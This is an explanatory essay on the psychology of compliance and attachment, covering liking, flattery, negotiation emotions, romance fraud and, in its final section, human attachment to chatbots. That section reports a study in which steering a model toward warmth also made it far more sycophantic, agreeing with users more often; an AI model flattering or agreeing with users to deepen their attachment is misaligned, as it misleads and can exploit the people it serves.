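PsyBlog's *The Influence of Fleeting Attraction* describes a 2001 study in which Jerry Burger and colleagues tested how little liking is needed for people to agree to a request. Students chose 20 adjectives from a list of 50 to describe themselves, then saw a list that another participant had supposedly chosen. The two lists had 17, 10 or 3 adjectives in common. On the way out, each student met the other participant, who was working for the researchers. She asked the student to read an eight-page essay and write a page of comments.

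When the lists were similar, 77% of the students agreed, compared with 60% when they were moderately similar and 43% when they were dissimilar. Similarity therefore added 17 percentage points compared with the middle group. That is half of the gap between 77% and 43%, which PsyBlog describes as liking almost doubling compliance. The other half comes from students' reluctance to help someone unlike themselves. Compliance also rose after a short conversation, and even after the two had sat together in silence for a couple of minutes.

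In experiments published in 2004, Burger's group used similarities that reveal nothing about a person. About 62% of women agreed to comment on an essay when they believed they shared a birthday with the requester, compared with 34% of those who did not. In another experiment, the researchers told students that they and the requester had the same type of fingerprint. This greatly increased compliance if the type was said to be found in 2% of people. If it was said to be found in 80%, about half the students agreed, not significantly more than in a control group.

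The researchers' abstract, reproduced in Barking Up The Wrong Tree's *What’s an easy way to get others to agree to help you*, relates these results to the psychologist Fritz Heider's idea that people who see themselves as belonging together feel warmly towards each other. On this account, two strangers feel they belong together if they share a rare type of fingerprint, but not a common one. People also gave more to a charity collection when the collector had their first name, but not when the sick child she was collecting for did.

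A conversation can also make a stranger seem like a friend. Burger and Caldwell (2011) cite an experiment in which people complied more often after a short dialogue with the requester than after a monologue. They suggest that the exchange resembled the way friends talk, so people responded as if a friend were asking.

### Liking, mood and the wish to impress

In the 1990s, Daniel Howard, Charles Gengler and Ambuj Jain tested whether people comply with someone pleasant because they like that person or because they are in a good mood, which could make them more helpful to anyone. They had a professor either greet students by name after a single class or show that he had forgotten their names, then invite them to buy cookies. Students whose names he remembered bought more often, and their opinion of him predicted whether they bought better than their mood did.

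A later experiment at a Polish secondary school separated mood from liking more directly. A trainee teacher greeted some pupils by name and others without using their names, and then either she or a colleague asked them to complete a 60-question survey at home. Pupils returned it sooner only if the trainee had used their names and made the request herself. If a good mood had been responsible, pupils greeted by name should have returned the survey sooner for the colleague too.

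Howard's group also tested whether the students were trying to please the professor. Some bought the 25-cent cookies where he could see, while others went to an unattended table in another room.

| | Professor would know | Professor would not know |
|---|---|---|
| He remembered the student's name | 92% bought | 64% bought |
| He had forgotten it | 50% bought | 25% bought |

Students bought more when the professor would know about it, so some of them probably wanted to make a good impression. But this motive cannot explain the effect of his remembering their names, which added about 40 points whether or not he would know. Fear of a bad mark is also an unlikely explanation, because the students whose names he remembered were no more worried about unfair marking than the others.

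Evidence that people comply to impress a bystander is weaker. In an American shopping centre, Bruce Rind and Daniel Benjamin found that men sitting with a woman bought nearly twice as many charity lottery tickets as men sitting alone. The prize was a weekend for two in Bermuda, which may have appealed more to men who had someone to take. When Renata Koscielniak repeated the experiment in Poland, she found no difference.

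### Obligation and trust

Liking is harder to separate from reciprocity, because a favour can make people both grateful to the person who did it and fond of them. In a 1971 experiment by Dennis Regan, a supposed fellow participant brought some people a soft drink and later asked them to buy raffle tickets. Regan concluded that obligation mattered more than liking. Ryan Goei and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2003.

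Burger and Richard Petty showed in 1981 that people can feel obliged to someone who has given them nothing. They offered students course credit for taking part in a study, then told those who agreed that the credit was not available and asked them to take part without it. When the same experimenter made both requests, 11 of 20 students agreed to the second. When a different experimenter made the second request, only 3 of 20 agreed, about the same as the 4 of 20 who agreed when no credit had been offered. The students seem to have felt committed to the person they had said yes to rather than to the study.

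People also tend to respond to a concession with one of their own. In 1975 Cialdini and colleagues asked students to spend two hours a week for at least two years counselling young offenders. Nearly all refused. The researchers then asked them to take some young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and half agreed, compared with 17% of students who had heard only the smaller request. Oliver Genschow and colleagues replicated the effect in a preregistered study published in 2021. The effect depends on the same person making both requests, which suggests that students were responding to the requester's apparent concession.

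Trust affects whether people agree to even small requests. People tend to underestimate how many strangers will agree to a favour when they ask in person, and to overestimate it when they ask by email. Those who ask by email know their own intentions are honest and don't realise how suspicious the email will look.

### Flattery and its motive

Kacmar, Carlson and Bratton define ingratiation broadly as an attempt to make oneself more attractive to others. People ingratiate themselves by doing someone favours, agreeing with their opinions or complimenting them. Flattery is complimenting someone to gain something.

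The best-known meta-analysis, Gordon's *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (1996), found that ingratiation made people better liked but had a much weaker effect on their performance ratings. An employee who praises her manager's presentation may therefore become better liked without persuading him that her own work is good. A 2014 review of research on job interviews, by Julia Levashina and colleagues, found a correlation of only 0.13 between tactics aimed at pleasing the interviewer and candidates' ratings, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation in ratings. Candidates' promotion of their own abilities had a correlation of 0.26.

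Flattery also becomes less effective when its motive is obvious. The psychologist Edward Jones noticed that people are most tempted to flatter someone whose goodwill they need, which is also when their compliments look most suspicious. In Gordon's data, laboratory experiments showed much larger effects than studies in real settings, where the average effect was negative. This difference was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for how transparent the flattery was, so flattery may work less well on colleagues than on strangers because colleagues are better at recognising it.

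People find it hard to distrust compliments they receive. Roos Vonk argued in 2002 that recipients want to believe the praise, and therefore judge a flatterer more kindly than bystanders do. In 2010 Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta gave people a printed leaflet in which a shop praised their sense of style. People who had time to think discounted the praise, but their immediate reactions to the shop were more favourable. So a compliment may have some effect even when it obviously isn't personal, which is also relevant to flattery by chatbots.

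### Why people give way to anger

In a negotiation, people may concede most to someone they dislike. Gerben van Kleef (2004), in *Emotion in social conflict*, compared two predictions about how people respond to an angry opponent. One is that emotions are contagious, so an angry buyer makes the seller angry and unwilling to compromise. The other is that the seller takes the anger as a sign that the buyer is close to walking away, and lowers her demands to save the deal.

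In the first experiment, 128 students played mobile phone sellers and negotiated by computer over the price, warranty and service contract. They earned points for favourable terms and could exchange them for lottery tickets, but only if they reached a deal. The buyer was a computer program that made the same offers to everyone. Three times during the negotiation, the students read what they believed were the buyer's private plans. Some of these notes included an angry remark, such as "This offer makes me really angry", some a happy remark, and some no emotion. The researchers told the students that the buyer did not know they could see the notes, so that the anger would not look like a tactic.

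| Buyer's apparent emotion | Points the seller gave up over six rounds | Seller's impression of the buyer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 210 | 1.68 |
| None | 173 | 2.75 |
| Happiness | 122 | 3.55 |

Sellers liked the happy buyer best and conceded least to him. A seller lost 50 points for each $5 cut in price, so the difference between the angry and happy conditions was about $9 on a price that could range from $110 to $150. Sellers caught some of the buyer's anger, but this did not make them bargain harder. Van Kleef suggests that strategic considerations overrode the contagion.

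In the second experiment, with 103 students, the buyer conceded a little, a moderate amount or a lot. When he conceded a little, sellers gave up 240 points to an angry buyer and only 73 to a happy one. When he conceded a lot, they gave up 208 to an angry buyer and 166 to a happy one, a difference that was not significant. This fits the idea that people use emotion to judge whether a deal is at risk, because a buyer who keeps improving his offer is unlikely to walk away.

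Sellers also guessed the buyer's limit. When the buyer conceded little, they thought he was closer to his limit if he was angry than if he was happy, and these guesses explained about 40% of the effect of his emotion on their concessions. In the journal version, *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations* (2004), van Kleef and his co-authors call this use of emotion to estimate an opponent's limit "tracking".

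The overall difference between the angry and happy conditions in that experiment was about 0.9 standard deviations, which is very large for this kind of research, but each of the six groups had only about 15 students. The evidence that large concessions weaken the effect is mixed. Of three tests, only the one that followed sellers' demands round by round was significant. The test on total points conceded narrowly missed significance, and the one on sellers' guesses about the buyer's limit was not significant. The buyer was a program that never responded to what the sellers did, so the experiment cannot show what happens when both sides get angry.

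### When anger backfires

Steinel, Van Kleef and Harinck (2008) contrast the results on anger with work by Shirli Kopelman and colleagues, in which positive emotion produced more cooperation. They argue that the outcome depends on how a negotiator communicates the emotion. The other side can learn what to change from "I'm angry about this offer", but hears "I'm angry with you" as an insult. In their research, anger about the offer won larger concessions than anger at the person. Happiness with the offer won smaller concessions than happiness with the person, perhaps because someone who is happy with an offer doesn't need a better one.

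Marwan Sinaceur and Larissa Tiedens found in 2006 that negotiators who showed anger won concessions only from people with poor alternatives to a deal. This gives some independent support to van Kleef's explanation, since a seller with another buyer waiting can let an angry one leave. Fieke Harinck and van Kleef later found that anger helped only in conflicts of interest, such as those over money, and provoked retaliation when people disagreed about values.

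A negotiator who fakes anger risks being found out. Stéphane Côté and colleagues reported in 2013 that people made higher demands of a negotiator who put on an angry face without feeling angry than of one who looked neutral, because they trusted the faker less. Even genuine anger can backfire. In experiments by Lu Wang and colleagues, people conceded more to angry opponents but covertly took revenge on them afterwards.

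### Disappointment and guilt

Disappointment can win concessions without a threat. In 2006 van Kleef, Carsten De Dreu and Antony Manstead compared opponents who seemed disappointed or worried with others who seemed guilty or regretful. Participants conceded more to the disappointed or worried opponents, who appeared to be getting too little, and less to the guilty ones, apparently because guilt suggested that the opponent had taken too much and ought to give some back. Yet participants had a better impression of the guilty opponents, so they again conceded less to the people they liked more.

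People who distrusted the opponent were largely unaffected by his emotions, presumably because they suspected him of acting. Showing disappointment can also make a negotiator look weak. Gert-Jan Lelieveld and colleagues found in 2013 that it brought better offers when it made the other side feel guilty, but could bring worse ones when it did not, for example when the disappointed negotiator belonged to a rival group.

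### Couples and friends who are too considerate

People who care about each other may concede so readily that they both lose. Suppose Maya and Tom are planning a holiday. Maya cares most about going to the coast, and Tom cares most about camping. The points show how much they would each value an option.

| | Maya's points | Tom's points |
|---|---|---|
| **Destination** | | |
| Coast | 80 | 0 |
| Lakes | 40 | 10 |
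| Mountains | 0 | 20 |
| **Accommodation** | | |
| Hotel | 20 | 0 |
| Guesthouse | 10 | 40 |
| Tent | 0 | 80 |

If Maya and Tom split the difference on both questions, they will stay in a guesthouse by the lakes and get 50 points each (40 + 10 for Maya, 10 + 40 for Tom). If they camp on the coast, they will get 80 each. The compromise looks fair, but it gives them a combined 100 points instead of 160.

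They can do even worse by being generous. If Maya gives way on the destination and Tom on the accommodation, they stay in a mountain hotel and get 20 points each. To find the better deal, one of them has to say which question matters more and refuse to give way on it, which may feel selfish.

In a 1983 experiment on this kind of negotiation, William Fry, Ira Firestone and David Williams compared dating couples with pairs of strangers. The couples put less pressure on each other and tended to reach agreements worth less in total. Joan Ben-Yoav and Dean Pruitt found in 1984 that consideration for the other person need not have this effect. Pairs who expected to work together later did worse than other pairs if they had not set themselves demanding targets, but better if they had. With such targets, they had to look for an agreement that satisfied both sides.

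The loss of points may also overstate what a couple gives up. Jared Curhan and colleagues reported in 2008 that negotiators who valued the relationship more could end up with less money but a better relationship. Maya may well prefer a slightly worse holiday to an argument about it. The loss is clearest when both would have been glad to camp on the coast but neither thought to suggest it. Lasting bonds can also affect how people judge one another, which a single negotiation does not measure.

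### From small favours to large ones

Most of these experiments involved an hour's unpaid work, a few coins or a lottery ticket. *Behavioral effects of interpersonal attraction* (Baron, 1971) is unusual because it varied the size of the request. Baron led 60 female students to like or dislike a woman by showing them that she agreed or disagreed with all 12 of their questionnaire answers and had rated them very favourably or unfavourably. She then asked them to return a notebook to someone in their dormitory, carry some heavy books several blocks to the library, or borrow those books again in their own name and keep them for her.

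Liking increased compliance only when the request was relatively large. This may be because most people will return a notebook even for someone they dislike, so liking can make little difference. However, each group had only ten women, and Baron's largest request was still modest. The woman making the request also took back the books before anyone had carried them, so the experiment measured whether participants agreed to help, not whether they followed through.

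The elaboration likelihood model predicts that cues such as liking matter less when people have good reason to think carefully, so liking might have less effect on requests involving someone's savings or legal rights. But someone who trusts the person asking may see no need to check, and a friend can return with a slightly larger request next week. Most of the laboratory studies ended after one or two requests.

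We also can't assume that similarity adds the same number of percentage points to compliance with every request. In Burger's adjective experiment, similarity raised compliance from 60% to 77%, which multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 2.2. If it multiplied the odds by the same amount for a request that only 1% of people would normally accept, about 2.2% would accept it. A swindler who approached 10,000 people would then have about 220 victims instead of 100. Nobody has shown that the multiplier stays the same for such requests.

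Some swindlers recruit victims through churches and clubs, where people lose large sums to someone they like. Liking may not be the only reason they hand over the money, since they may also have known the swindler for years and seen friends apparently profit. Reports of such frauds also rarely count the members who liked the swindler just as much but kept their money.

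## How does attachment change judgement of the person one is attached to?

Attachment to a person is more than liking them. A woman who loses her savings to a man from her church, for example, may have known him for ten years and called him the night her mother died. Most research on such bonds builds on attachment theory, which the British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed from the 1950s onwards after seeing how badly young children coped with separation from their parents.

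### What activates the attachment system

Bowlby argued that humans are born with a system that makes them seek a protector when they are frightened, ill or in pain. Mikulincer and Shaver (2020), in *Enhancing the "Broaden and Build" Cycle of Attachment Security in Adulthood*, say a good protector provides a safe haven and a secure base. A mother is a safe haven when she comforts a boy who has fallen off a swing, and a secure base when he gets back on and dares to go higher because she is sitting nearby.

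In the 1960s the psychologist Mary Ainsworth began observing one-year-olds whose mothers left them briefly in an unfamiliar room. When their mothers returned, most soon calmed down and went back to playing with toys. Ainsworth called these infants secure. Others ignored their mothers, or clung to them and stayed angry.

Cindy Hazan and Phillip Shaver applied attachment theory to adult love in 1987. They printed three short descriptions of how people feel in relationships in a Denver newspaper and asked readers which fitted them best. Of the first 620 respondents, 56% chose the secure description, 25% the avoidant one and 19% the anxious one. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical, but the study started a large field of research.

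Adult bonds seem to form slowly. Hazan and Debra Zeifman reported in 1994 that people turned to a new partner for company and comfort fairly early, but generally used the partner as a secure base only after about two years. Someone can therefore be passionately in love without yet being attached in Bowlby's full sense. Many studies of couples do not separate passionate love from attachment.

### Seeking comfort and giving it

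*Neural basis of attachment-caregiving systems interaction* attributes a man's urge to look after his wife when she is in hospital to a caregiving system, separate from the system that makes him want her care when he is frightened. The caregiving system responds to signs of another person's distress and motivates people to relieve it.

Both urges can make people give way, but for different reasons. The man may follow his wife's advice because he feels safe with her. He may lend money to his brother because the brother is in trouble, even if he would never take the brother's advice. Some people are especially prone to this. *Using the K‐Means Node Clustering Method and ROC Curve Analysis* describes over-activated caregivers, who exaggerate other people's needs and are always eager to help, often intrusively.

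Experiments on what encourages or inhibits caring have given mixed results. Hurt feelings reduced people's empathy in one study and increased it in another (Cassidy et al., 2017, *Influences on Care for Others*).

### Anxious and avoidant styles

Researchers have largely replaced Hazan and Shaver's three types with two dimensions, anxiety and avoidance. A widely used questionnaire, the revised Experiences in Close Relationships scale, has 18 statements for each dimension. *Attachment Style and Its Relationships with Early Memories of Separation Anxiety* explains that people answer about their relationships in general, not only the current one.

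Attachment scores are continuous, and most people are somewhere in the middle, though psychologists still speak of "anxious people". A person's style also varies between relationships. Baldwin, Keelan and colleagues (1996), in *Social-Cognitive Conceptualization of Attachment Working Models*, found that most people had experienced several styles. A woman may be secure with her sister and anxious with her boyfriend, so her general score is an uncertain guide to how she will judge either of them.

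Neither attachment style makes someone simply easy or hard to persuade. Anxious people crave affection from their partners but also distrust it, according to *Perceived Social Support Moderates the Link between Attachment Anxiety and Health Outcomes*. They might give in to keep a partner while still suspecting that partner of lying.

### Idealising a partner

In a study published in 1996, Sandra Murray, John Holmes and Dale Griffin asked dating and married couples to rate themselves, their partners and their ideal partners. People described their partners more favourably than the partners described themselves, and their descriptions were biased towards their own ideals. Those who idealised their partners more were also happier with them. The same researchers followed 121 dating couples for a year and found that the couples who idealised each other most were the most likely to stay together.

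These findings are correlational, so the bond may not have caused the flattering view. People may stay with partners who really are close to their ideal. A partner's self-rating is also a poor measure of what the partner is really like, since they may be modest.

Garth Fletcher and Patrick Kerr's 2010 meta-analysis used studies that compared people's judgements about their partners and relationships with an outside benchmark. On average, the judgements were slightly too favourable (a correlation of 0.09, equivalent to about 0.2 standard deviations), but they also tracked the benchmarks fairly well (a correlation of 0.47).

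The bias may be larger when people predict the future. In a 1999 study by Tara MacDonald and Michael Ross, students, their parents and their roommates predicted how long the students' relationships would last. The students were more optimistic, more confident and less accurate than the others. But the students' ratings of their relationship's quality predicted its survival better than their parents' and roommates' ratings did. The students had the relevant information but seem to have set it aside when they made their forecasts.

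### The benefit of the doubt

Steven McCornack and Malcolm Parks studied lie detection in dating couples in 1986. People in more involved couples were more confident that they could read their partners and more inclined to assume that their partners were telling the truth. This made them worse at spotting lies. Closer couples may also have differed in other ways, and assuming honesty is sensible with a partner who rarely lies.

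People with an anxious attachment style seem to judge their partners less generously. In two studies reported in *Working Models of Attachment and Attribution Processes in Intimate Relationships*, participants imagined their partners letting them down. More anxious participants explained the behaviour in ways that reflected badly on the relationship, felt more upset, and were more inclined to respond in ways likely to start a row. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for depressed mood, self-esteem and general pessimism.

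In a well-known 2002 experiment, Eli Finkel, Caryl Rusbult and colleagues tested whether commitment makes people more forgiving. They had students answer questions that drew attention either to their commitment to a partner or to their independence. Those asked about commitment were less inclined to end or neglect the relationship after imagined betrayals. In 2016, 16 laboratories repeated the experiment, following a plan fixed in advance, and found little or no effect. But in the replication the questions did not change how committed people felt, so it could not test whether commitment leads to forgiveness. This left the idea without experimental support, although committed people do report forgiving more.

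### Warnings and the fear of loss

Researchers can't warn randomly chosen people that their partners are dishonest, so most evidence about warnings comes from couples whose families happened to disapprove. In 1972 Richard Driscoll and colleagues reported that couples whose parents interfered more over the following months also came to feel more in love. They called this the Romeo and Juliet effect. Colleen Sinclair and colleagues repeated the study with about 400 people in 2014 and did not find the effect. Relationships tended to do worse when friends and family disapproved. This does not show that people believed the warnings, because constant disapproval can wear a couple down even if neither partner thinks it is justified.

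Fear of losing someone could also make people avoid noticing what is wrong. Jeffry Simpson, William Ickes and Tami Blackstone tested this in 1995 with 82 dating couples. The partners discussed pictures of possible dates in front of each other. Some couples saw very attractive people and others saw less attractive ones. Afterwards, each person watched a recording of the discussion and guessed what their partner had been thinking. The least accurate guesses came from people who were close to their partners but unsure of them, and who had heard them discuss very attractive people. The couples who guessed least accurately were more likely to still be together four months later.

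The researchers varied the attractiveness of the pictures, but not how close or insecure the couples were. A later analysis, however, found that people high in attachment anxiety read their partners' thoughts more accurately when the situation was threatening. Fear seems to make some people pay less attention to what their partners are thinking and others pay more.

Noticing a partner's faults can also make insecure people feel more secure. *Putting the partner within reach* (2005) found that people with low self-esteem tended to think their partners were too good for them, which made them doubt their partners' love. In three experiments, they felt more secure after the researchers narrowed this gap by pointing to strengths in the participant or flaws in the partner. A friend who points out a boyfriend's minor failings may therefore make him seem easier to keep.

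### What people have already put in

Caryl Rusbult's investment model explains why people remain in relationships that make them unhappy. Commitment rises with satisfaction and with investment, meaning whatever a person would lose by leaving, such as a shared home, mutual friends or years of effort. Commitment falls when the alternatives look better. A dissatisfied wife may still be strongly committed if she has nowhere else to live.

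In 2003, Benjamin Le and Christopher Agnew pooled studies of more than 11,000 people. Commitment to a relationship had an average correlation of 0.68 with satisfaction, −0.48 with the quality of alternatives and 0.46 with investment. These three measures accounted for nearly two-thirds of the variation in commitment, and commitment predicted whether couples stayed together. Most of the figures come from questionnaires on which the same person rated everything, which may have inflated them.

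People can feel this kind of commitment and still judge their partner accurately. In 1995 Rusbult and John Martz studied 100 women at a shelter for victims of domestic violence. Women with less money and fewer alternatives were more committed to their partners, and more committed women were more likely to go back. A woman may know exactly what her partner is like and go back because she can't afford to live alone.

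People deciding whether to leave a partner can make the mistake of counting losses that leaving would not cause. If Anna stays with Ben because she would lose her home, she is considering a real consequence of leaving. If she stays because she spent £5,000 on his failed business, she is making the mistake, since the money is gone whether she stays or leaves. Economists call this the sunk cost effect. In 2018, Sara Rego and colleagues tested it by asking 951 people to imagine an unhappy relationship. Those who read that they had already invested money or effort in it were more likely to say they would stay, but time already spent made no difference. The scenarios were randomly assigned, so the description caused the change, but the experiment did not test decisions about real partners.

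### Reminders of security

A bond can also help people face unpleasant facts, just as a child goes higher on a swing when a parent is nearby. Psychologists test this with security priming, which reminds people of being loved and supported. They may ask participants to picture someone who comforts them, or flash that person's name or words such as "love" too briefly for participants to notice.

In *Taking on Board Liability-Focused Information*, Kumashiro and Sedikides (2005) gave 110 students a hard test that supposedly measured intelligence. The students then spent about 15 minutes writing about their best relationship, their worst one, or one they felt neutral about. The experimenters told them all they had done poorly and asked how much they wanted detailed information about their weaknesses. Those who had written about their best relationship averaged 5.05 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared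 with 4.01 and 4.21 in the other groups, although they expected the information to be just as unpleasant as the other groups did.

A second experiment with 95 students separated closeness from pleasantness. Thinking of a supportive acquaintance did not have the same effect as thinking of someone both close and supportive, and higher self-esteem did not explain the difference. The effect accounted for only about 6% of the variation in interest in the first experiment and 5% in the second. Both p-values were between .01 and .05, a range that Soto and Schimmack advise readers to distrust. Kumashiro and Sedikides measured the students' stated interest in the criticism, but not whether they would learn anything from it.

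Reminders of security may also reduce hostility towards outsiders. Across five studies in Mikulincer and Shaver's *Attachment Theory and Intergroup Bias* (2001), people responded less negatively to outsiders after such reminders because the outsiders seemed less threatening. In the first study, Jewish Israeli students rated one Jewish and one Arab student after the researchers had flashed them words related to security, pleasant words such as "success", or neutral words such as "table". The researchers included the pleasant words to rule out mood as the explanation. *Cutting Gordian Knots*, by another team, reports that reminders of security also reduced hostility and aggression towards outsiders in four experiments.

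Across 120 published and unpublished studies of security priming, with 18,949 participants, the average effect was about 0.5 standard deviations. The effect was slightly smaller on thinking than on feeling, and checks for selective publication gave mixed results. There is some reason to doubt an average this large, because similar experiments on other topics have often failed to replicate. Of 70 close replications of social priming experiments, 12 of the 18 involving an original researcher succeeded, but none of the 52 by independent teams did.

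Security priming has done somewhat better in at least one direct test. *Does Your Love Lift Me Higher?*, a preregistered replication with 281 participants, again found that thinking of a loved one made people feel more secure and more willing to explore, but did not confirm that it made them feel more energetic. All these measures were self-reports, and someone who has just written about a loving partner can probably guess which answers the researchers expect.

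Bodily measures avoid that problem, but they also need a proper comparison. In *The Dual Function Model of Attachment Security Priming*, Ai, Gillath and Karantzas (2020) interviewed each of 74 students twice, once about a painful break-up and once about a time when someone had supported them. Cortisol fell when the interview about support came second and rose when it came first. The researchers take this to mean that security calms people under stress and otherwise prepares them for action. But no student had a neutral interview, so the fall may have been ordinary recovery from stress.

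The effects also seem short-lived. Mikulincer and Shaver acknowledge in their 2020 review that the effects disappear once the experiment is over, though early evidence suggests that repeated reminders can have effects lasting for days. Gillath, Liese and Karantzas (2025), in *Can a One-Time Subtle Attachment Security Priming Impact Outcomes*, tested single reminders outside the laboratory and reported that posters with security cues made people more helpful.

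Most of these experiments remind people of someone trustworthy and then have them judge something else, so they do not show that a wife who feels secure with her husband will weigh the evidence about him more fairly. *Attachment working models and cognitive openness in close relationships* (1999) comes closer to testing this. It gave participants information about their partners that contradicted their expectations and measured how far they changed their minds. Secure people revised their opinions more and remembered the unexpected information better, but mainly when it was favourable. This openness would help them recognise that a partner is kinder than they expected, but would be of little help if the partner were secretly taking their money.

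Security priming also makes people more trusting in general, according to Mikulincer and Shaver. Whether that improves their judgement depends on whether the people around them are honest.

### Romance fraud

In romance fraud, a criminal builds a relationship to steal from the victim. *Romance Scams* describes three stages. The swindler sets up a false profile, often with a stranger's photographs. He then grooms the victim by sending affectionate messages for months or even years. Once she has fallen in love, he carries out the sting, asking for money with one excuse after another.

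A romance swindler can exploit both of the urges that attachment theory describes, the urge to seek comfort from a loved one and the urge to care for them. While grooming a victim, he comforts her when she tells him about a bad day. When he later claims to be in hospital abroad and unable to pay, she wants to rescue him. Once she has sent money, she may send more because stopping would mean accepting that she has lost both the money and the relationship.

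The psychologist Monica Whitty interviewed 20 romance scam victims for a study published in 2013 and found that the swindlers' excuses often escalated. Some swindlers began by asking for a small gift, while others claimed a crisis straight away. *Romance Scams* summarises research in which many victims described the swindler as an ideal partner to whom they could tell anything. Most found losing the relationship more upsetting than losing the money. Many also struggled to separate the criminal from the character he had played, even after learning who he was. This may be the clearest sign that attachment can continue after the belief behind it has gone, though the evidence depends on what victims remembered afterwards.

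The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) reported that losses to romance scams rose by 22% in 2025. Its bulletin gives the total as $1.48 million, which must be a misprint for billion, because the FTC's data for the first nine months already show $1.16 billion. NordVPN's *The cost of heartbreak* (2026) breaks down the losses for those nine months. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3, 2026) and Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre publish separate figures.

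| Reports in 2025 | Number | Reported losses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| NordVPN, from FTC data, January to September | 33,914 reports with a loss | US$1.16 billion | about US$34,000 |
| IC3, full year | 23,159 complaints | US$929 million | about US$40,000 |
| National Anti-Scam Centre, full year | 1,330 people | A$28.6 million | about A$21,500 |

The averages are misleading because a few people lose enormous sums. In the nine-month American data, the median loss among those who lost money was about $2,050. The totals are also incomplete. *The Mental Health Impacts of Internet Scams* notes that few victims report romance scams, partly out of embarrassment. Surveys can reach people who never went to the police, but few respondents will have been victims. Whitty and Tom Buchanan based their estimate of more than 230,000 British victims on a survey of about 2,000 adults, in which 0.65%,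 or roughly 13 people, said they had been scammed this way.

Even a complete count of romance scam victims could not show how often love leads people to hand over money, because it would leave out those who fell in love and did not pay. Suppose 200 people fall in love with a swindler and 20 of them pay him. Interviews with those 20 would make it look as if love almost always leads to payment. The other 180 kept their money, and few of them would appear in police records. Some may have listened to a daughter or a bank clerk, and others may have found the swindler's photograph on someone else's profile.

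Official data do include some people who avoided a loss, since 39% of the American reports mention none. But these people noticed the fraud and chose to report it, so they may differ from those who stopped replying.

Studies that compare victims with other people are more informative. In 2014 Buchanan and Whitty surveyed 853 online daters and 397 members of a support group for victims, including people who had lost nothing. In both groups, people more inclined to idealise romantic partners were more likely to have been victims, while loneliness made no detectable difference. This fits the research on couples, but the victims answered after the fraud, which may itself have changed how they answered questions about idealised love.

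## Do people become attached to AI systems?

The victims of romance fraud believed that the invented person they loved was real, but most people who talk with a chatbot know that nobody is typing the replies. Whether they can still become attached to it is a fairly new question, although psychologists have known since the 1990s that people apply social rules to machines.

In one experiment, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University had people work with a computer and then rate how well it had done. People gave kinder ratings when they entered them on that computer than on a different one, as if to spare its feelings. In 1997 B. J. Fogg and Nass tested flattery on 41 students. Some received praise from a computer during a task, although they knew the praise was unrelated to their performance. They still felt better, thought they had done better and rated the computer more highly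 than students who got neutral feedback. Praise that students believed to be sincere had much the same effect.

Nass thought people automatically follow social rules whenever a machine gives the right cues, such as using language. If so, someone can be polite to a computer without believing it has feelings. The effect may also depend on novelty. When Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in a 2023 study, people were no longer polite to desktop computers. Politeness is also weak evidence of a bond, because people are polite to bank clerks they will never see again.

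### Feeling close to a stranger

Psychologists can make two strangers feel close quickly by having them take turns answering increasingly personal questions. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) used a 15-minute online version of this method with 492 students. Each student exchanged written answers with a partner and then rated how close they felt to them. The partner's answers had been prepared in advance, some by real students and others by a language model, PaLM 2, which the researchers had asked to invent six students and answer on their behalf.

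When the researchers told participants that their partner was human, the AI's answers made participants feel closer to the partner than real students' answers did in "deep talk" about personal and emotional subjects. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The AI's answers contained more words about the self, feelings and other people, which seems to explain the difference. When the researchers said that the partner was an AI, participants felt less close and wrote shorter replies, but they still felt closer to it than they had at the start.

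The human answers came from only six students, who had about 90 seconds for each question, so the AI's advantage may not hold against a larger group with more time. Neither the AI nor the human partners could react to what participants wrote, which is a large part of most friendships. The result is still worrying for romance fraud, because a scammer who uses a chatbot to write messages will also claim that they come from a human.

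### Setting the warmth of a chatbot

Attachment takes time to form, so testing for it requires repeated contact. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough experiment so far. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults, representative of the population in age, gender and race, to talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people talked with an AI once and answered further questions about a month later.

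The researchers varied how strongly the AI behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user. If a user mentions a bad day at work, a relationship-seeking AI might joke about it, claim to know the feeling and ask how the user's sister is. A relationship-avoiding AI might list ways to manage a workload.

Kirk and colleagues produced these differences by altering the model's internal calculations rather than giving it written instructions, which a user can override by asking it to be friendlier. A language model turns the text it receives into long lists of numbers, which pass through many layers of calculation before the model produces each word. Using about 16,000 pairs of friendly and formal replies, the researchers found a set of numbers, *v*, that made friendly replies more likely when added at one of the middle layers and formal replies more likely when subtracted. They changed the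 model's usual numbers at that layer, *A*, to *A* + λ*v*, with λ set at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0 the model behaved as normal.

When simulated users asked the AI to change its manner, its behaviour barely shifted with this method, while models that relied on written instructions changed a great deal. In a separate study, 297 people confirmed that the AI seemed more relationship-seeking as λ rose and that it remained coherent.

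However, making the model friendlier also made it more likely to agree with whatever a user said. Its score on tests of this tendency rose from 37% to 89% across a slightly wider range of settings than the main experiment used. People also like other humans more when they agree with them, so some of the effects of a relationship-seeking AI may come from its agreement.

### What happened over the month

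The main analysis compares the two relationship-seeking settings with the two relationship-avoiding ones. Participants gave all these ratings on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Difference with relationship-seeking AI |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Feeling that it understood them (perceived understanding) | +10.3 |
| How engaging it was | +7.4 |
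| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (separation distress) | +6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| Wanting to discuss problems with it, or using its advice and information (reliance) | +2.7 |
| Comfort in telling it personal things | +2.5 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |

These differences were modest, and those for reliance and sharing personal things were only just significant. Average scores for separation distress, perceived understanding and reliance were about 42 to 50, so the typical participant was close to the middle of the scale.

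Most effects peaked at a moderate warmth setting of 0.5. The strongest setting put some people off, perhaps because an AI that claims to have had a childhood seems creepy. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models and estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28 on their scale, already fairly near the level at which most effects peaked.

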